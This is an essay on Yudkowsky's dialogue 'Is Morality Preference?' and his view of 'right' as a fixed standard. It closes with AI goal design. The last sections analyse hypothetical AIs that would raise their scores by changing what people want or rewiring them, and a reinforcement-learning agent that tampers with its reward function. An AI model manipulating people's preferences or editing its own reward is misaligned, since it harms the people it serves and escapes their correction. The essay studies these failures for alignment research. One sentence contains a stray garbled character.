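# Yudkowsky's "Is Morality Preference?": Morality, Wanting and the Choice of a Goal for AI

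## The dialogue and its argument about wanting and duty

"Is Morality Preference?" is a short philosophical dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. He published it on 5 July 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit he had helped found in 2000. An ongoing problem there was what goal to give a very capable machine. Yudkowsky had proposed an answer in 2004, and his 2008 posts on morality discuss the philosophy behind it.

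That philosophy is metaethics, the study of what people mean when they call an act right, whether such a statement can be true, and how anyone could find out. It differs from ethics, which is the study of which acts are right. A recurring technical term is "terminal value", which means something a person values for itself and not as a means to something else. People usually value their children's happiness this way, but value money as a means.

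The day before, in a post called "Moral Complexities", Yudkowsky had asked hard questions about two views. Morality-as-preference is the view that moral claims are about what people want, and that nothing further needs explaining. He asked why "I want the pie" and "it is right that I should get the pie" then seem to mean different things, why anyone would want to change what they want, and whether "moral error" and "moral progress" refer to anything. Morality-as-given is the view that nobody can change what is right by changing what people want. He asked how a world where a moral claim is true would then differ from one where it is false, and whether the whole human race could be mistaken about it.

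In the dialogue, Subhan defends morality-as-preference and Obert defends morality-as-given. Yudkowsky states in a disclaimer at the start of the sequel, *Is Morality Given?*, that neither character speaks for him.

### Pie, indignation and the man with the hidden cellar

Subhan opens by claiming that once we have described what people want, no separate subject of morality remains to discuss. Obert replies with an example in which a stranger asks for a slice of the pie Obert is holding. If the stranger says he wants some, Obert has no reason to doubt him. If the stranger says it is right that he should get some, Obert may well doubt it, even without suspecting him of lying. The two statements don't seem to mean the same thing, because they call for such different evidence.

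If "it is right" reported the speaker's own wants, the objection would succeed. Subhan avoids it by treating the sentence as a claim about the hearer's wants. The stranger is asserting that Obert wants him to have a slice, and he can easily be wrong about that, so there is room for doubt. On this account, moral speech reminds people of what follows from their own wants, because they do not know all of it. Obert may want hungry people fed and not have connected this with the person in front of him.

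Obert finds this psychologically unrealistic. The stranger will be indignant if he is refused, which is an odd way to react when a reminder fails. Subhan first suggests that the stranger is only frustrated at getting no pie, but people frustrated by a stuck door don't feel that the door has wronged them. Subhan then argues that a social norm is a widely shared want, and that indignation evolved as a display that warns the refuser about the consequences of offending others in the tribe and reminds onlookers that they too may want the hungry fed.

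That may well be how indignation arose, but it leaves open what the indignant person is claiming. A commenter on the post offered a better theory than Subhan's. The commenter proposed treating "X is right" as a warning that if you don't do X, I will class you as someone who takes the benefits of cooperation and gives nothing back. This explains indignation, which signals that help will stop. It also explains why nobody can change what is right by a private decision, since the standard is useful only if others apply the same one. But to accept this theory, Subhan would have to give up the idea that "right" reports what the hearer wants, because it would refer instead to a common rule that the hearer may not care about at all.

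Obert then argues that people also draw the distinction in private, when there is no one to remind or warn. They think that they want one thing but that another is right. Subhan sees this as a conflict between two wants, one of which the person knows society shares. Obert responds with the example of a German who hides Jews in his basement during the Second World War, against the wants of the society around him. Subhan suggests that the man's real group may be "good Christians" or "humanitarians" rather than his neighbours. Obert thinks this gets the order backwards, because people choose such groups by looking for others who share their moral beliefs. The two agree that this is testable and talk of betting on it.

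Subhan then says that even if the resister defies every group he belongs to, his desire to preserve life is still *his* desire. Until this point, morality-as-preference had definite content because it held that moral wants are the socially shared ones. Subhan now gives that up and lets any want count. Obert replies that the man himself might think that he dearly wishes to stay out of it and keep his family safe, but that it is his duty to hide these people. He distinguishes wanting from duty while defying society, and someone could draw the same distinction alone in a spacesuit a thousand light-years from company, so the difference between private and shared wants cannot explain it.

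Subhan suggests that a duty might just be a want that comes with a different emotion. Obert answers that duties don't depend on our whims, because we can order a different pizza topping tomorrow without guilt but cannot choose to make murder good. Subhan replies with a saying attributed to Schopenhauer, that a man can do as he wills but not will as he wills. He argues that we can't decide to stop disliking murder, just as we can't decide that salad will taste better to us than cheeseburgers.

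Subhan's reply is a good one to what Obert actually said. If duty is distinguished by our inability to change it at will, the same is true of many ordinary tastes. (One reader objected that people can spoil their own taste for cheeseburgers by lacing a few with an emetic, but that takes about a week and can't be done just by deciding to.) Obert needs a stronger claim. When someone's palate changes, by whatever route, so that they prefer salad, salad really does taste better to them, and there is no further fact for them to be wrong about. But coming to enjoy murder would not make it all right. Obert doesn't make this argument in the exchange about pizza, so Subhan doesn't have to answer it.

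### When people change their morals

When people change their moral views, Obert describes them as updating a belief. He says Subhan must describe them as changing a want, which is puzzling because it is unclear why anyone would want to do that. Subhan offers several explanations. Brains change over time, people discover that they had misdescribed their own wants, and society changes or comes to look different. Mostly, though, he denies that the wants have changed. Someone who starts out favouring Communism and ends up opposing it may have wanted higher living standards throughout, but changed his mind about the means after looking at the history of Russia. Subhan challenges Obert to produce a case in which terminal values change, and not just beliefs about which acts have which consequences.

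Obert gives the example of a believer who disapproves of premarital sex because God forbids it, then loses his faith and comes to approve of it. The man had disapproved because he thought God had the power to ordain what is right, or the knowledge to tell him, not because he feared Hell. Subhan dismisses the example as confusion about God. This is his weakest answer in the dialogue, because the example is a problem for him on either reading. Suppose the believer changed his mind only about a means, as the ex-Communist did. The only end the prohibition served, as Obert describes it, was doing what is right. If the man wanted to do what is right, then rightness is part of what he wanted, and Subhan has not explained it in terms of wanting. If he didn't want that, then a terminal value has changed and Obert has met the challenge.

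The next case concerns an argument with a man from a society that practises female circumcision. Obert thinks the two sides would disagree about whether the consequences for the woman matter morally, not about what the consequences are. Subhan wonders whether the man falsely believes that women have no feelings. Obert says the man has more probably never considered the question, because he sees no obligation to care. He adds that the Old Testament punishes a woman with death for wearing men's clothing, without explaining how the rule benefits women. The verse in Deuteronomy actually calls the practice an abomination and names no penalty, but Obert is right that it lacks such an explanation, which is the part his argument needs.

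Obert makes his best argument when Subhan asks, "So they wanted different things than you; what of it?" Societies moved from those attitudes to votes for women because people said that the treatment of women was a great wrong, not that they would personally prefer to treat women better. Someone who calls a practice wrong has to justify the claim, whereas someone who states a preference does not. Similarly, an opponent of slavery can ask why a difference of colour makes it right to enslave other people when it is wrong to enslave you, your family or your friends. Someone expressing a pure preference can consistently answer that he just likes his own family better, so the argument can only move a person who accepts that he owes a reason for the distinction.

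Subhan calls this an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because its truth would be unwelcome. The charge is mistaken, because Obert's point is that reasoning about right and wrong follows rules that reasoning about likes and dislikes does not, and not that morality-as-preference would have bad effects. Subhan has a better reply when he says that people have a fairness instinct, a notion that the tribe should have the same rules for everyone. This would explain why the argument about slavery works on those who have the instinct. Obert thinks the demand for the same rules is an achievement of three thousand years of moral philosophy, not an instinct. Subhan answers that someone could test that, and Obert moves on to his next question.

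One reader saw no mystery in people's terminal values changing in response to argument. The reader argued that these values were never a copy of the genes' "goal" of reproduction, so there was no reason for evolution to make them unchangeable, and a brain whose values responded to argument may have served its genes better. This explains how such change is possible, but it doesn't answer Obert's question of why a person who wants one thing should regard coming to want another as a correction.

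### Progress, or a random walk

Obert lists free speech, democracy and the end of slavery among the results of moral change. Subhan answers that someone who wanders at random and compares every past position with his present one will see a continuous "advance" towards where he now stands.

He is right mathematically. If a society's values move like a point taking independent steps of length one in random directions, the average squared distance between the point's present position and its position *k* steps ago is *k*. The point was therefore typically about five units away twenty-five steps ago and about ten units away a hundred steps ago. Anyone who grades past ages by their closeness to the present will find that the grades rise, on average, up to today, even though the path has no direction. People at any other endpoint would find the same, so "Look how much better things are now" is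 not evidence of a trend.

The appearance of moral progress isn't evidence against real progress either. Both a random walk and real progress would produce it, and Subhan has given no reason to think that the actual history was random. Telling the two apart requires a description of the trend that doesn't use present values as the standard. In the comments, a reader raised this problem for Obert's side. Scientific progress has such a measure, because later theories predict more, but the reader asked what quantity free speech and democracy increase. Another reader answered "justice", and the first objected that everyone would define that word as they liked.

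Obert's remarks on slavery suggest a candidate, that societies drop distinctions for which nobody can give a reason. Subhan partly agrees. He says that if the arguments that move people keep moving them the same way as they think of more arguments, one may speak of a direction, and even of a person's "ideal wants". But the direction would still come from the people whom the arguments move. That seems correct, but Obert would concede less than it appears by accepting it. He needs some moral changes to correct a mistake, and whether the standard for a mistake lies inside or outside human beings is a separate question.

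### "Whether you want to or not"

By now Obert suspects that Subhan's view can accommodate anything, because Subhan can call whatever Obert's mind does a still more modified want. Obert asks why a brain can't compute duties as well as desires, and Subhan asks what the difference is. Obert answers that a duty is something you must do "whether you want to or not". Subhan objects that Obert's brain would then be computing something it wants to do whether it wants to or not. Each accuses the other of incoherence, and the dialogue ends.

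Obert's definition of a duty as something you must do whether or not you want to is coherent in both a narrow and a broad sense of "want". In the narrow sense, to want something is to feel inclined towards it. The German in Obert's example wants to stay out of trouble in this sense, but hides the refugees anyway. A duty that binds him whether or not he feels inclined is a familiar idea. In the broad sense, a person wants whatever his brain finally decides on. The definition still makes sense, because people often fail to do what they have a duty to do. The contradiction appears only when Subhan replaces Obert's "must" with "wants to", and only someone who already accepted morality-as-preference would grant him that replacement.

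The broad sense has another problem. If wanting is just whatever moves a person to act, then no act could count against the claim that people do their duty because they want to, which makes the claim uninformative. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Hanson on Morality*, made a similar complaint about Hanson's principle that it is usually fine to do what you want, to get what you want. Economists of the Austrian school take it as an axiom that everybody always does what they want, so the principle doesn't rule out any act. Subhan also can't hold to the broad sense consistently. In his account of the pie, Obert wanted the hungry fed but failed to act on it, so wanting can't be the same as what Obert's brain decides.

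A similar, older argument is used to defend psychological egoism, the theory that everyone's ultimate aim is always their own welfare. Its defenders often argue that even a generous man does what he himself wants. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, answered them in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He granted that love of one's neighbour is one's own affection and that satisfying it is one's own pleasure. But if that is enough to make it self-love, he argued, then no creature can possibly act from anything else. Butler wrote that this "is not the language of mankind", and that if it were, we would still need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his advantage from one who knowingly ruins himself to help a friend.

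Subhan is not an egoist, since he accepts that a wish to feed the hungry is really about the hungry. But Butler's point about language still applies to him. If we call duty a want, we will need a new word for wants that are felt as duties and not as wishes, as the German's was. Another of Butler's arguments answers a reader who sided with Subhan because, in the reader's view, people just maximise the good feelings their decisions produce, and conscience is one source of those feelings. Butler observed that getting a thing would bring no pleasure unless one had first cared about it. Similarly, a man who felt no concern for the refugees would have no guilt to avoid by hiding them.

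Even if every dutiful act did spring from a want, that wouldn't establish Subhan's thesis, which concerns what moral claims are *about*, not what causes people to act. An astronomer's belief about Jupiter is a state of the astronomer's brain, but it is still about Jupiter. Obert makes much the same point when he says that an appeal his brain judges may still be an appeal to something more than his desires.

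### Duty as a special kind of want

Subhan's best defence is the remark about flavour that he made early but never developed. Philosophers use "pro attitudes" for a wide mix of attitudes, including wanting water, craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire, they still dispute whether these are fundamentally one mental state or many. Subhan could say that a sense of duty is a pro attitude with its own features: we can't change it by deciding to, we feel guilty when we go against it, and we apply it to other people's conduct as well as our own. This version is not true by definition, since psychologists might find that moral judgement works quite differently from other pro attitudes.

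It also weakens Obert's appeal to the way people talk. A reader who returned to the post some years later noted that people don't use "that's yummy" like "I want that" either, yet nobody concludes that deliciousness is more than preference. There is evidence that people hear moral claims in a similar way. Theriault and Young (2018) argue that earlier experiments exaggerated the gap between morals, facts and preferences, because participants had to class each moral claim as true, false or an opinion. In a 2017 study, they and their colleagues instead had people rate each claim on three scales from 1 to 7, for how much it was about facts, about preferences and about morality. Participants rated the moral claims as more like preferences than like facts. This gives Subhan some support, though people can misjudge what their own words commit them to, and the ratings don't show whose preferences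 the claims are about.

Duty and inclination need not conflict, though Obert's examples may suggest that they do. Bortolotti and Jefferson (2016), in *Moral Preferences*, argue that satisfying one's preferences is compatible with trying to live up to one's moral standards, and that acting morally need not involve self-sacrifice. This helps Subhan, but not enough, because two things can be compatible without being the same. A person who gladly does his duty may still think that it would have been his duty even if he had hated it. The flavour theory does not yet explain the obligation to give reasons, since a person can decline to justify a want, however solemn it feels.

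The first commenter on the post wrote that we can be uncertain, and change our minds, about both morality and our own wants. If so, much of Obert's evidence favors neither side. A person who revises his moral views after an argument may have learned something about what is right or about what he wanted all along, and an observer couldn't tell which. The commenter also found it coherent, and hard to rule out, that there is a morality beyond our wants, and equally hard to rule out that most people want, at least in part, to act morally. If both are true, Subhan would be right that wants move people but wrong that people are talking about their wants when they talk about morality.

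Another reader wanted to separate two questions: whether moral sentences are meant to state truths, and whether there are any moral facts for them to state. A moral realist answers yes to both. For someone who answers no to both, "murder is wrong" is a kind of booing. If moral sentences are meant to state truths but there are no moral facts, then all of them are false, which philosophers call error theory. Subhan fits badly into this scheme because he, like Obert, answers yes to both questions. On his account, "it is right that I should get some pie" is a statement, and it is true if the hearer has the relevant want. He and Obert disagree about which facts make such statements true. A third reader asked whether Obert really needed those facts to lie outside the mind, or whether they could come from the design of the human brain. This reader also asked whether the two might end up agreeing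 if Subhan stretched "want" far enough.

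## Yudkowsky's own answer: "right" names a fixed standard

In the sequel, *Is Morality Given?*, Obert has to defend his own view. Subhan asks how a universe where murder is wrong would differ from one where it is right, and how anyone could detect the difference. Obert can answer only that murder seems wrong to him, much as the sky seems blue to a hunter-gatherer who has no idea what the sky is.

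### The Space Cannibals, the stone tablet and the pill

Subhan describes an alien species, the Space Cannibals, whose ancestors ate one another. The Cannibals take oaths very seriously, which holds their society together, but they enjoy killing and see nothing wrong with it. When they execute someone, even for a traffic offence, they bid for the right to tear out the offender's throat. No fact or argument would change their minds. Obert doubts that such a species is possible. Subhan answers that a mind is a physical device, so for every mind that values something there could be another that disvalues it just as much.

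Obert says that if the Cannibals landed on Earth and began cutting throats, they would be mistaken, probably because they start from a bad axiom. Subhan asks whether humans might be the ones with the bad axiom. If they can't be, human nature settles what is right, which is close to Subhan's own view. If they can, perhaps we ought to murder and no argument could ever show us that we should. Subhan sees no difference between a morality that holds independently of what anyone cares about and a stone tablet that reads "Thou Shalt Murder" and gives no reasons.

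His other argument is that if morality were independent of human beings, it would be remarkable for it to match what evolution happened to produce. Obert thinks that love is good and that happiness is better than pain, and natural selection explains why humans care about both. Obert suggests that humans evolved the ability to perceive morality by luck, then admits that this isn't plausible. A reader of the dialogue strengthened the argument by adding that if evolution and game theory fully explain why murder seems wrong to us, it would have seemed wrong whatever the independent moral truth was. The fact that it seems wrong is therefore no evidence about that truth.

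One of Obert's replies still holds. Subhan argues that following any standard, whether it comes from God or from the structure of the universe, is a person's own decision and so a matter of preference. Obert grants that the decision is his. But he argues that if a pill made him want to commit murder, his preference would change and murder would still be wrong. He concedes that Subhan's view fits more easily into a universe of quarks, but thinks it is wrong about the pill.

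### What the word stands for

Yudkowsky set out his own view in *The Meaning of Right*, published on 29 July 2008. He agrees with Obert about the pill but doesn't appeal to a stone tablet. His first example is a train heading for a child tied to the tracks. If it is right to flip a switch that stops the train, then, other things being equal, it is right to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backward from an outcome to the actions that would cause it. Yudkowsky had once questioned whether human life and happiness had any value, but he says it never occurred to him to question whether rightness passes backward in this way.

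A simple planning program works in a similar way. Its programmer marks the states in which the child lives, and the program then works backward, marking every state that leads to one of those. It also works forward from its available actions to find the states it can reach, and it has a plan when the two searches meet.

This explains why pressing the button matters, but not why the child matters. Someone could answer that the child may grow up to be a great scientist, or cite a general rule that children should live, but then we can ask why that outcome or that rule matters. Yudkowsky proposes replacing the word "right" with what it stands for. For a program that only saves children, it would stand for "leads to the child living". For a human, it stands for a far larger computation, which includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives.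 Nobody can write this computation out, just as nobody can list the neurons in their own brain.

The computation also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if he heard them. His present values therefore only approximate the ones he would hold after hearing every argument, so far as there is a single such set. So people who once thought they should enslave defeated enemies could have been morally wrong by their own standard, if there were arguments that would have changed their minds.

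Rightness of this kind is not a physical part of events, but that doesn't make it unreal. If you divide seventeen objects into groups of five, two are left over. No instrument can detect that remainder in the objects, but anyone who says it is three is mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is a property of this sort, though much harder to compute.

### The pill on two readings of "right"

Yudkowsky borrows a distinction from programming between two-place and one-place functions. "Sexy" can be a two-place function, which takes an admirer and the person admired as inputs. It can also be a one-place function, which has a particular admirer's taste built in and takes only the person admired as input.

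Suppose Obert has standard S today, and the pill would give him standard K, by which killing for fun is fine. He swallows the pill and kills a stranger. If "right" is a two-place function of a person and a situation, we have to apply the standard Obert has at the time, which is K, and the killing is right. If "right" is a one-place function of the situation alone, then the word as Obert uses it today means S, and by S the killing is wrong because someone has died for another person's amusement. Obert's altered brain is now one of the facts of the situation, but it doesn't change the standard that applies. If he says after taking the pill that murder is right, he is using the word for a different standard, and on Yudkowsky's account something other than morality controls what he does.

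Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's theory, describes someone considering a pill that would make him think it right to murder children. On the two-place reading, he could reason that the murders he will commit will be right by then, so he has no objection to the pill. On the one-place reading, taking the pill is wrong because the murders it would lead to are wrong.

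*Morality as Fixed Computation*, which Yudkowsky posted in August 2008, makes the same point with two calculators. One computes 2 + 3, and it makes a mistake if it displays anything but 5. The other computes what it will itself display when someone presses "2", "+" and "3", so whatever it displays is correct, even if it is 7. Yudkowsky was thinking about an AI with the goal "Do what I want", but the comparison applies to people too. If whatever we finally decided on were right, we would be like the second calculator. He thinks we are like the first, except that we can't read the question we are answering.

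The first calculator's display depends on its transistors, but the sum 2 + 3 is not about transistors. Yudkowsky used this distinction in the comments under *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), when a reader asked how personal preferences differ from other goods. You can持persuade a friend who likes walnuts to choose rocky road ice cream over almond praline by mentioning the walnuts, without mentioning that he likes them, so the argument has the same form as a moral one. Yudkowsky proposed testing whether a change in the friend's preferences would change what is right for him to do. If he came to prefer almonds, it would be right for him to choose the praline, so the justification for his choice depends on his state of mind. If he came to enjoy murder, it still would not be right for him to murder. A brain produces both judgements, but only the one about ice cream appeals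 to the state of that brain as a reason. Obert needed this stronger claim when he and Subhan argued about pizza toppings.

On this account, Subhan is correct that nothing outside minds supplies the standard, that evolution explains why humans have it, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. Obert is correct that wanting something doesn't make it right, and that people can be mistaken about morality and correct themselves. The Cannibals' killings are wrong, but Obert was mistaken to look for a bad axiom in their reasoning, because the Cannibals aren't trying to answer the question humans ask when they use the word "right".

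Obert had also appealed to the philosopher G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, which holds that whatever natural property someone offers as the meaning of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. *The Meaning of Right* answers that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same thing, and that if anyone could write out both in full, the question would be whether A is A. The question seems open because nobody can write them out. This shows how the two could be the same without this being obvious, but it gives no independent reason to believe they are.

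### What fixes the standard

The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to reject that summary. Ord replied that if "should" refers to a particular question for each person, Yudkowsky needed to say what determines that question. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, after which no argument would change her values again. Ord asked whether Mary's question is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

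Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments. When the question is extrapolated, it may well become one about everyone's pleasure, and he thought the ordinary word "should" refers to the extrapolated version. His view is very close to Ord's summary. They differ mainly if we imagine that Mary has taken a murder pill. Ord's formula, taken literally, then depends on what the altered Mary would attempt if she were fully informed. Arbital rules this out by tying "right" to a person's actual mind at a particular moment, so imagined changes to that mind make no difference.

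Ord's question was familiar. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, had discussed theories that explain value by what people would favour under suitable conditions. On Lewis's version, our values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis then had to ask which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and Yudkowsky's account faces the same two questions.

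Ord also asked whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before, or was wrong at one of the two times. For Yudkowsky, it depends on what caused the change. A change that the person's earlier standard would endorse, such as one that follows from learning a fact, is moral progress within the same standard. If a hostile AI rewires his brain, the AI has harmed him, and something other than "should" now directs his actions. Ord then raised a harder case, in which a person's first standard approves of a second and the second approves of a third, but the first does not approve of the third.

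It isn't clear which standard should count in that case. Yudkowsky conceded that people might end up with different values if they heard the same arguments in a different order, and that choosing a method of extrapolation is a moral judgement that others could dispute. His main idea for an AI was to consider all the orders and see how far the results agree. If they agree on very little, it is doubtful that "right" refers to one fixed standard.

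### Relativism and disagreement

Another commenter, Allan Crossman, called the view moral relativism. He wrote that whether an act meets a given person's standard is a matter of fact, but that nothing except the standards themselves shows one standard to be more correct than another. A reader called Roko agreed. Under the next post, Yudkowsky described his theory as "real and objective, just not universal", because whether the child is off the tracks doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings. Roko answered that if Yudkowsky had started with different beliefs, he would have called a different standard "morality".

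Arbital and the critics are both right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes moral realists as holding that there are objective, mind-independent moral facts. Arbital classifies Yudkowsky's theory as realist because, on his account, what a standard implies about a situation doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it implies. Critics call it subjectivist because which standard the word "right" refers to depends on the mind of the person using it. The theory still differs from the popular kind of relativism. A relativist of that kind would say that killing is right for the Cannibals, while Yudkowsky would say that it is wrong whoever does it.

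The philosopher Richard Chappell made a more damaging objection. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they disagree. But if Bob's "wrong" refers to Bob's standard and Sally's to Sally's, both claims could be true. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had raised the same problem in 1992 for any theory on which moral words refer to natural properties, and *moral twin earth* (2011) states it briefly. Suppose "right" refers to whatever property governs our practices of praise and blame, and that on Earth this property is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word for the same purposes, but a slightly different property governs their practices. The theory implies that we and they are talking about different things, though it seems obvious that we would be disagreeing. *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (Holland 2001) applies the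 example to theories like Lewis's.

Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob can't directly see what his own standard implies. A short description can have consequences that nobody could list. For example, a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can write more than 10^1439 ones before it halts, even with only six states and two symbols. Bob may have false beliefs about what a foetus is aware of, be confused about consciousness, or still be swayed by a Christian upbringing whose influence he now rejects. So Sally can tell him that he is wrong. Since both are human, their standards probably overlap enough for them to treat the question as a shared one until they find otherwise. Yudkowsky contrasts them with two imaginary AIs, one that only wants to make paperclips and one that only wants to make pencils, which act differently but have nothing to disagree about.

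This deals with most real arguments about abortion, but Chappell had stipulated that Bob's standard, fully worked out, prohibits abortion and that Sally's permits it. He thought they would still disagree, because the concept of morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. Yudkowsky has to deny this. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he writes that people who attach different functions to the word "fair" are not disagreeing but "just different people wanting different things". That is almost what Subhan said about societies that mistreated women. How often Subhan's description is correct then depends on how similar human standards are, which is an empirical question. Yudkowsky expects them to be similar because humans share so much of their psychology, but one reader doubted that humans share enough of it.

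Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start from shared language instead. Arbital lists Frank Jackson's theory among the closest predecessors of Yudkowsky's. In this theory, moral words get their meaning from their place in "folk morality", the network of beliefs people use in moral life. Some of these beliefs connect ordinary facts to moral ones (killing is typically wrong), some connect moral claims to each other (the best option is at least permissible), and some connect moral beliefs to action (people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians). If we write the whole network as one long statement and replace each moral word with a variable, we can define "right" without using any moral words. An act is right if and only if some set of properties is related as the statement describes and the act has the property that takes the place of "right".

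The relevant network is the "mature" one that people would converge on after removing inconsistencies and attitudes they should give up. Jackson and Pettit admit that there may be several such networks, and that some moral disputes would then be merely verbal. They count this as a drawback, but argue that every theory of moral language shares it, because we always have to find out whether two people mean the same thing by a word. That is a fair answer to the charge that only theories like Yudkowsky's have the problem, but the people on Moral Twin Earth still seem to disagree with us.

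### Luck and authority

Subhan's argument from coincidence was that evolution would have had to match a moral truth independent of us. Yudkowsky's account contains no such truth, so the argument doesn't apply to it, even though it may look lucky that evolution gave humans the same values they call right. Evolution explains why we use this standard, just as it explains why we can count. The reader's argument about evidence also loses its force, because moral intuitions are no longer supposed to detect anything beyond the human standard.

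By our standard, we are still lucky in a different sense, because we didn't evolve as Space Cannibals. But a Cannibal could call itself lucky, by its own standard, not to have evolved as a human. A reader of *Inseparably Right* noted that Yudkowsky's reassuring speech would work just as well on an AI that makes paperclips, if he told it that "good" means "maximises paperclips". Yudkowsky accepts that the reasoning is circular, but thinks we can judge our values only with the values we have, just as we can examine our reasoning only by reasoning. The circularity doesn't show that our values are mistaken, but the reasoning can't show that they are better than the Cannibals' in any sense the Cannibals would have to accept.

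Some people think that theories of this kind leave out morality's authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, drawing on Thomas Hobbes, distinguishes command from counsel. If you are standing on my foot, I could advise you that moving would make the world better by your own values, or I could demand that you get off. Moral condemnation seems more like the demand. On Yudkowsky's account, someone who says "that is wrong" is stating that an act fails a certain standard, which may be true and important without being a demand. A standard outside all minds wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because a fact about which outcome is best doesn't settle who may demand what from whom. Jackson and Pettit's account of why moral language is useful may help. People who live together need ways to settle competing claims, and a shared practice of making demands on one another could be one of them.

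Yudkowsky's "should" doesn't lapse when our wants change, which is one feature people associate with authority. In his paper in the 1989 symposium, Smith uses examples from the philosopher Philippa Foot to explain why this feature isn't enough for authority. If a man wants to go home, he should catch the noon train, but we withdraw that claim if he stops wanting to go home. We don't withdraw the claim that he shouldn't be cruel, even if kindness would serve none of his desires. But etiquette works the same way. It requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, whether or not the recipient cares, and nobody thinks he is irrational if he ignores the rule.

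Smith's paper is about what he calls "the moral problem". Three claims each seem plausible: moral judgements express beliefs; anyone who judges an act right has some motive to do it, unless he is irrational; and motives require desires. Together they seem inconsistent, because no belief about the world guarantees a desire. Smith tries to keep all three by defining rightness in terms of what we would favour under suitable conditions. Yudkowsky gives up the second claim, that judging an act right motivates any rational person to do it. An AI that only makes paperclips could work out exactly what humans mean by "right" and remain unmoved, without any error in its reasoning. Most people do care about what is right, because their own decisions approximate the standard. Yudkowsky doubts that an external authority could add anything. Even if a great light in the sky announced what was right, he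 writes, each person would still have to decide whether to follow it.

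## Why an AI told to satisfy preferences could change them

The dialogue never mentions AI. Yudkowsky drew the connection a month later in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, where he wrote that problems in moral philosophy have counterparts in the design of an AI's goals. If what is right is just what people want, as Subhan holds, then it seems enough to build an AI that gives people what they want.

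An AI with a preference-satisfaction target is meant to bring about whatever some person or group wants. To make this goal precise, a designer needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The AI then picks the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who gives an AI the principle "Do what I want". He sets aside the difficulty of turning an English sentence into a program and supposes that the AI ends up scoring outcomes like this:

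| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

Suppose an AI scores one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly wants and two for each unit of something he strongly wants. He weakly wants X, which is hard to get, while Y is easy to make, such as iron atoms. If the AI supplies X as he intended, it scores 20. If it makes Y and leaves him as he is, it scores 0, and it also scores 0 if it makes him want Y instead and then supplies X. But if it makes him want Y and then supplies Y, it scores 60. The score depends on what he wants after the AI has acted, and the AI can change what he wants. His opinion of the plan beforehand doesn't affect the score.

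An AI serving a whole population would have even more to gain from changing preferences. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) considered a very powerful machine that maximises the satisfaction of human desires. Nobody can fully satisfy a person whose preferences contradict each other, or two people who want the same prize. Muehlhauser and Helm thought the machine could probably satisfy desires more fully by rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

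### The repairs Yudkowsky rejects

A designer might cap the score, or count only whether the programmer gets what he wants and not how strongly he wants it. Suppose the AI scores 1 point if he gets it and 0 if he doesn't. If he wants X, which the AI has a 90% chance of obtaining, its expected score is 0.9. If the AI can reliably make him want Y instead, which it has a 99.9% chance of obtaining, its expected score rises to almost 0.999. So the AI still has an incentive to change him, and it now scores highest by making him want whatever it is most certain to obtain.

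If the designer instead strictly forbade the AI to modify the programmer, the AI couldn't talk to him, because talking to people modifies them. Even telling him that X had run out would change what he believes and perhaps what he wants.

The remaining option is to ban particular methods of changing preferences, such as drugs or brain surgery. Yudkowsky objects that a ban doesn't remove the AI's motive to change them, so a highly intelligent AI would look for methods the designer had not listed, including indirect ones.

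The arithmetic shows that a cap doesn't work, and a total ban on modifying people would make the AI useless. Yudkowsky predicts that an AI could find a gap in any list of forbidden methods, but he doesn't prove it. He states it as a general rule that nobody can patch a flawed design of this sort. His diagnosis of the flaw is more convincing. People don't think a future is good merely because their future selves get what they want. If they did, they would happily let someone make them want something easy to provide.

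A reader objected that some people do this to themselves. Ascetics train themselves to live simply, and plenty of people might take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that such people change what they want as a means and keep their terminal values. Someone who takes the pill wants to be healthy and to enjoy his food, and he judges the pill by the values he had before taking it. The AI's scoring rule does not include a check against the person's earlier values.

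### Scoring by the wants people have now

The argument defeats any goal that scores an outcome by the wants that exist in that outcome, but some preference-satisfaction goals score outcomes differently. One reader suggested holding the programmer's desire fixed in the calculation and letting only the quantities vary. Another suggested that the AI should do what its creator would have wanted at the time he created it. Under either rule, 20 units of X score 20 and 30 units of Y score 0, whatever the programmer comes to want. The two rows of the table are then identical, so the AI can't raise its score by changing what he wants.

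*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar rule for a machine's own goals, under which the machine acts to get high scores from a program called a reward function. A capable system might score higher by altering that program. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly gives points for rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, or squares that let it change the reward function itself. An ordinary agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds earn points and then collecting both.

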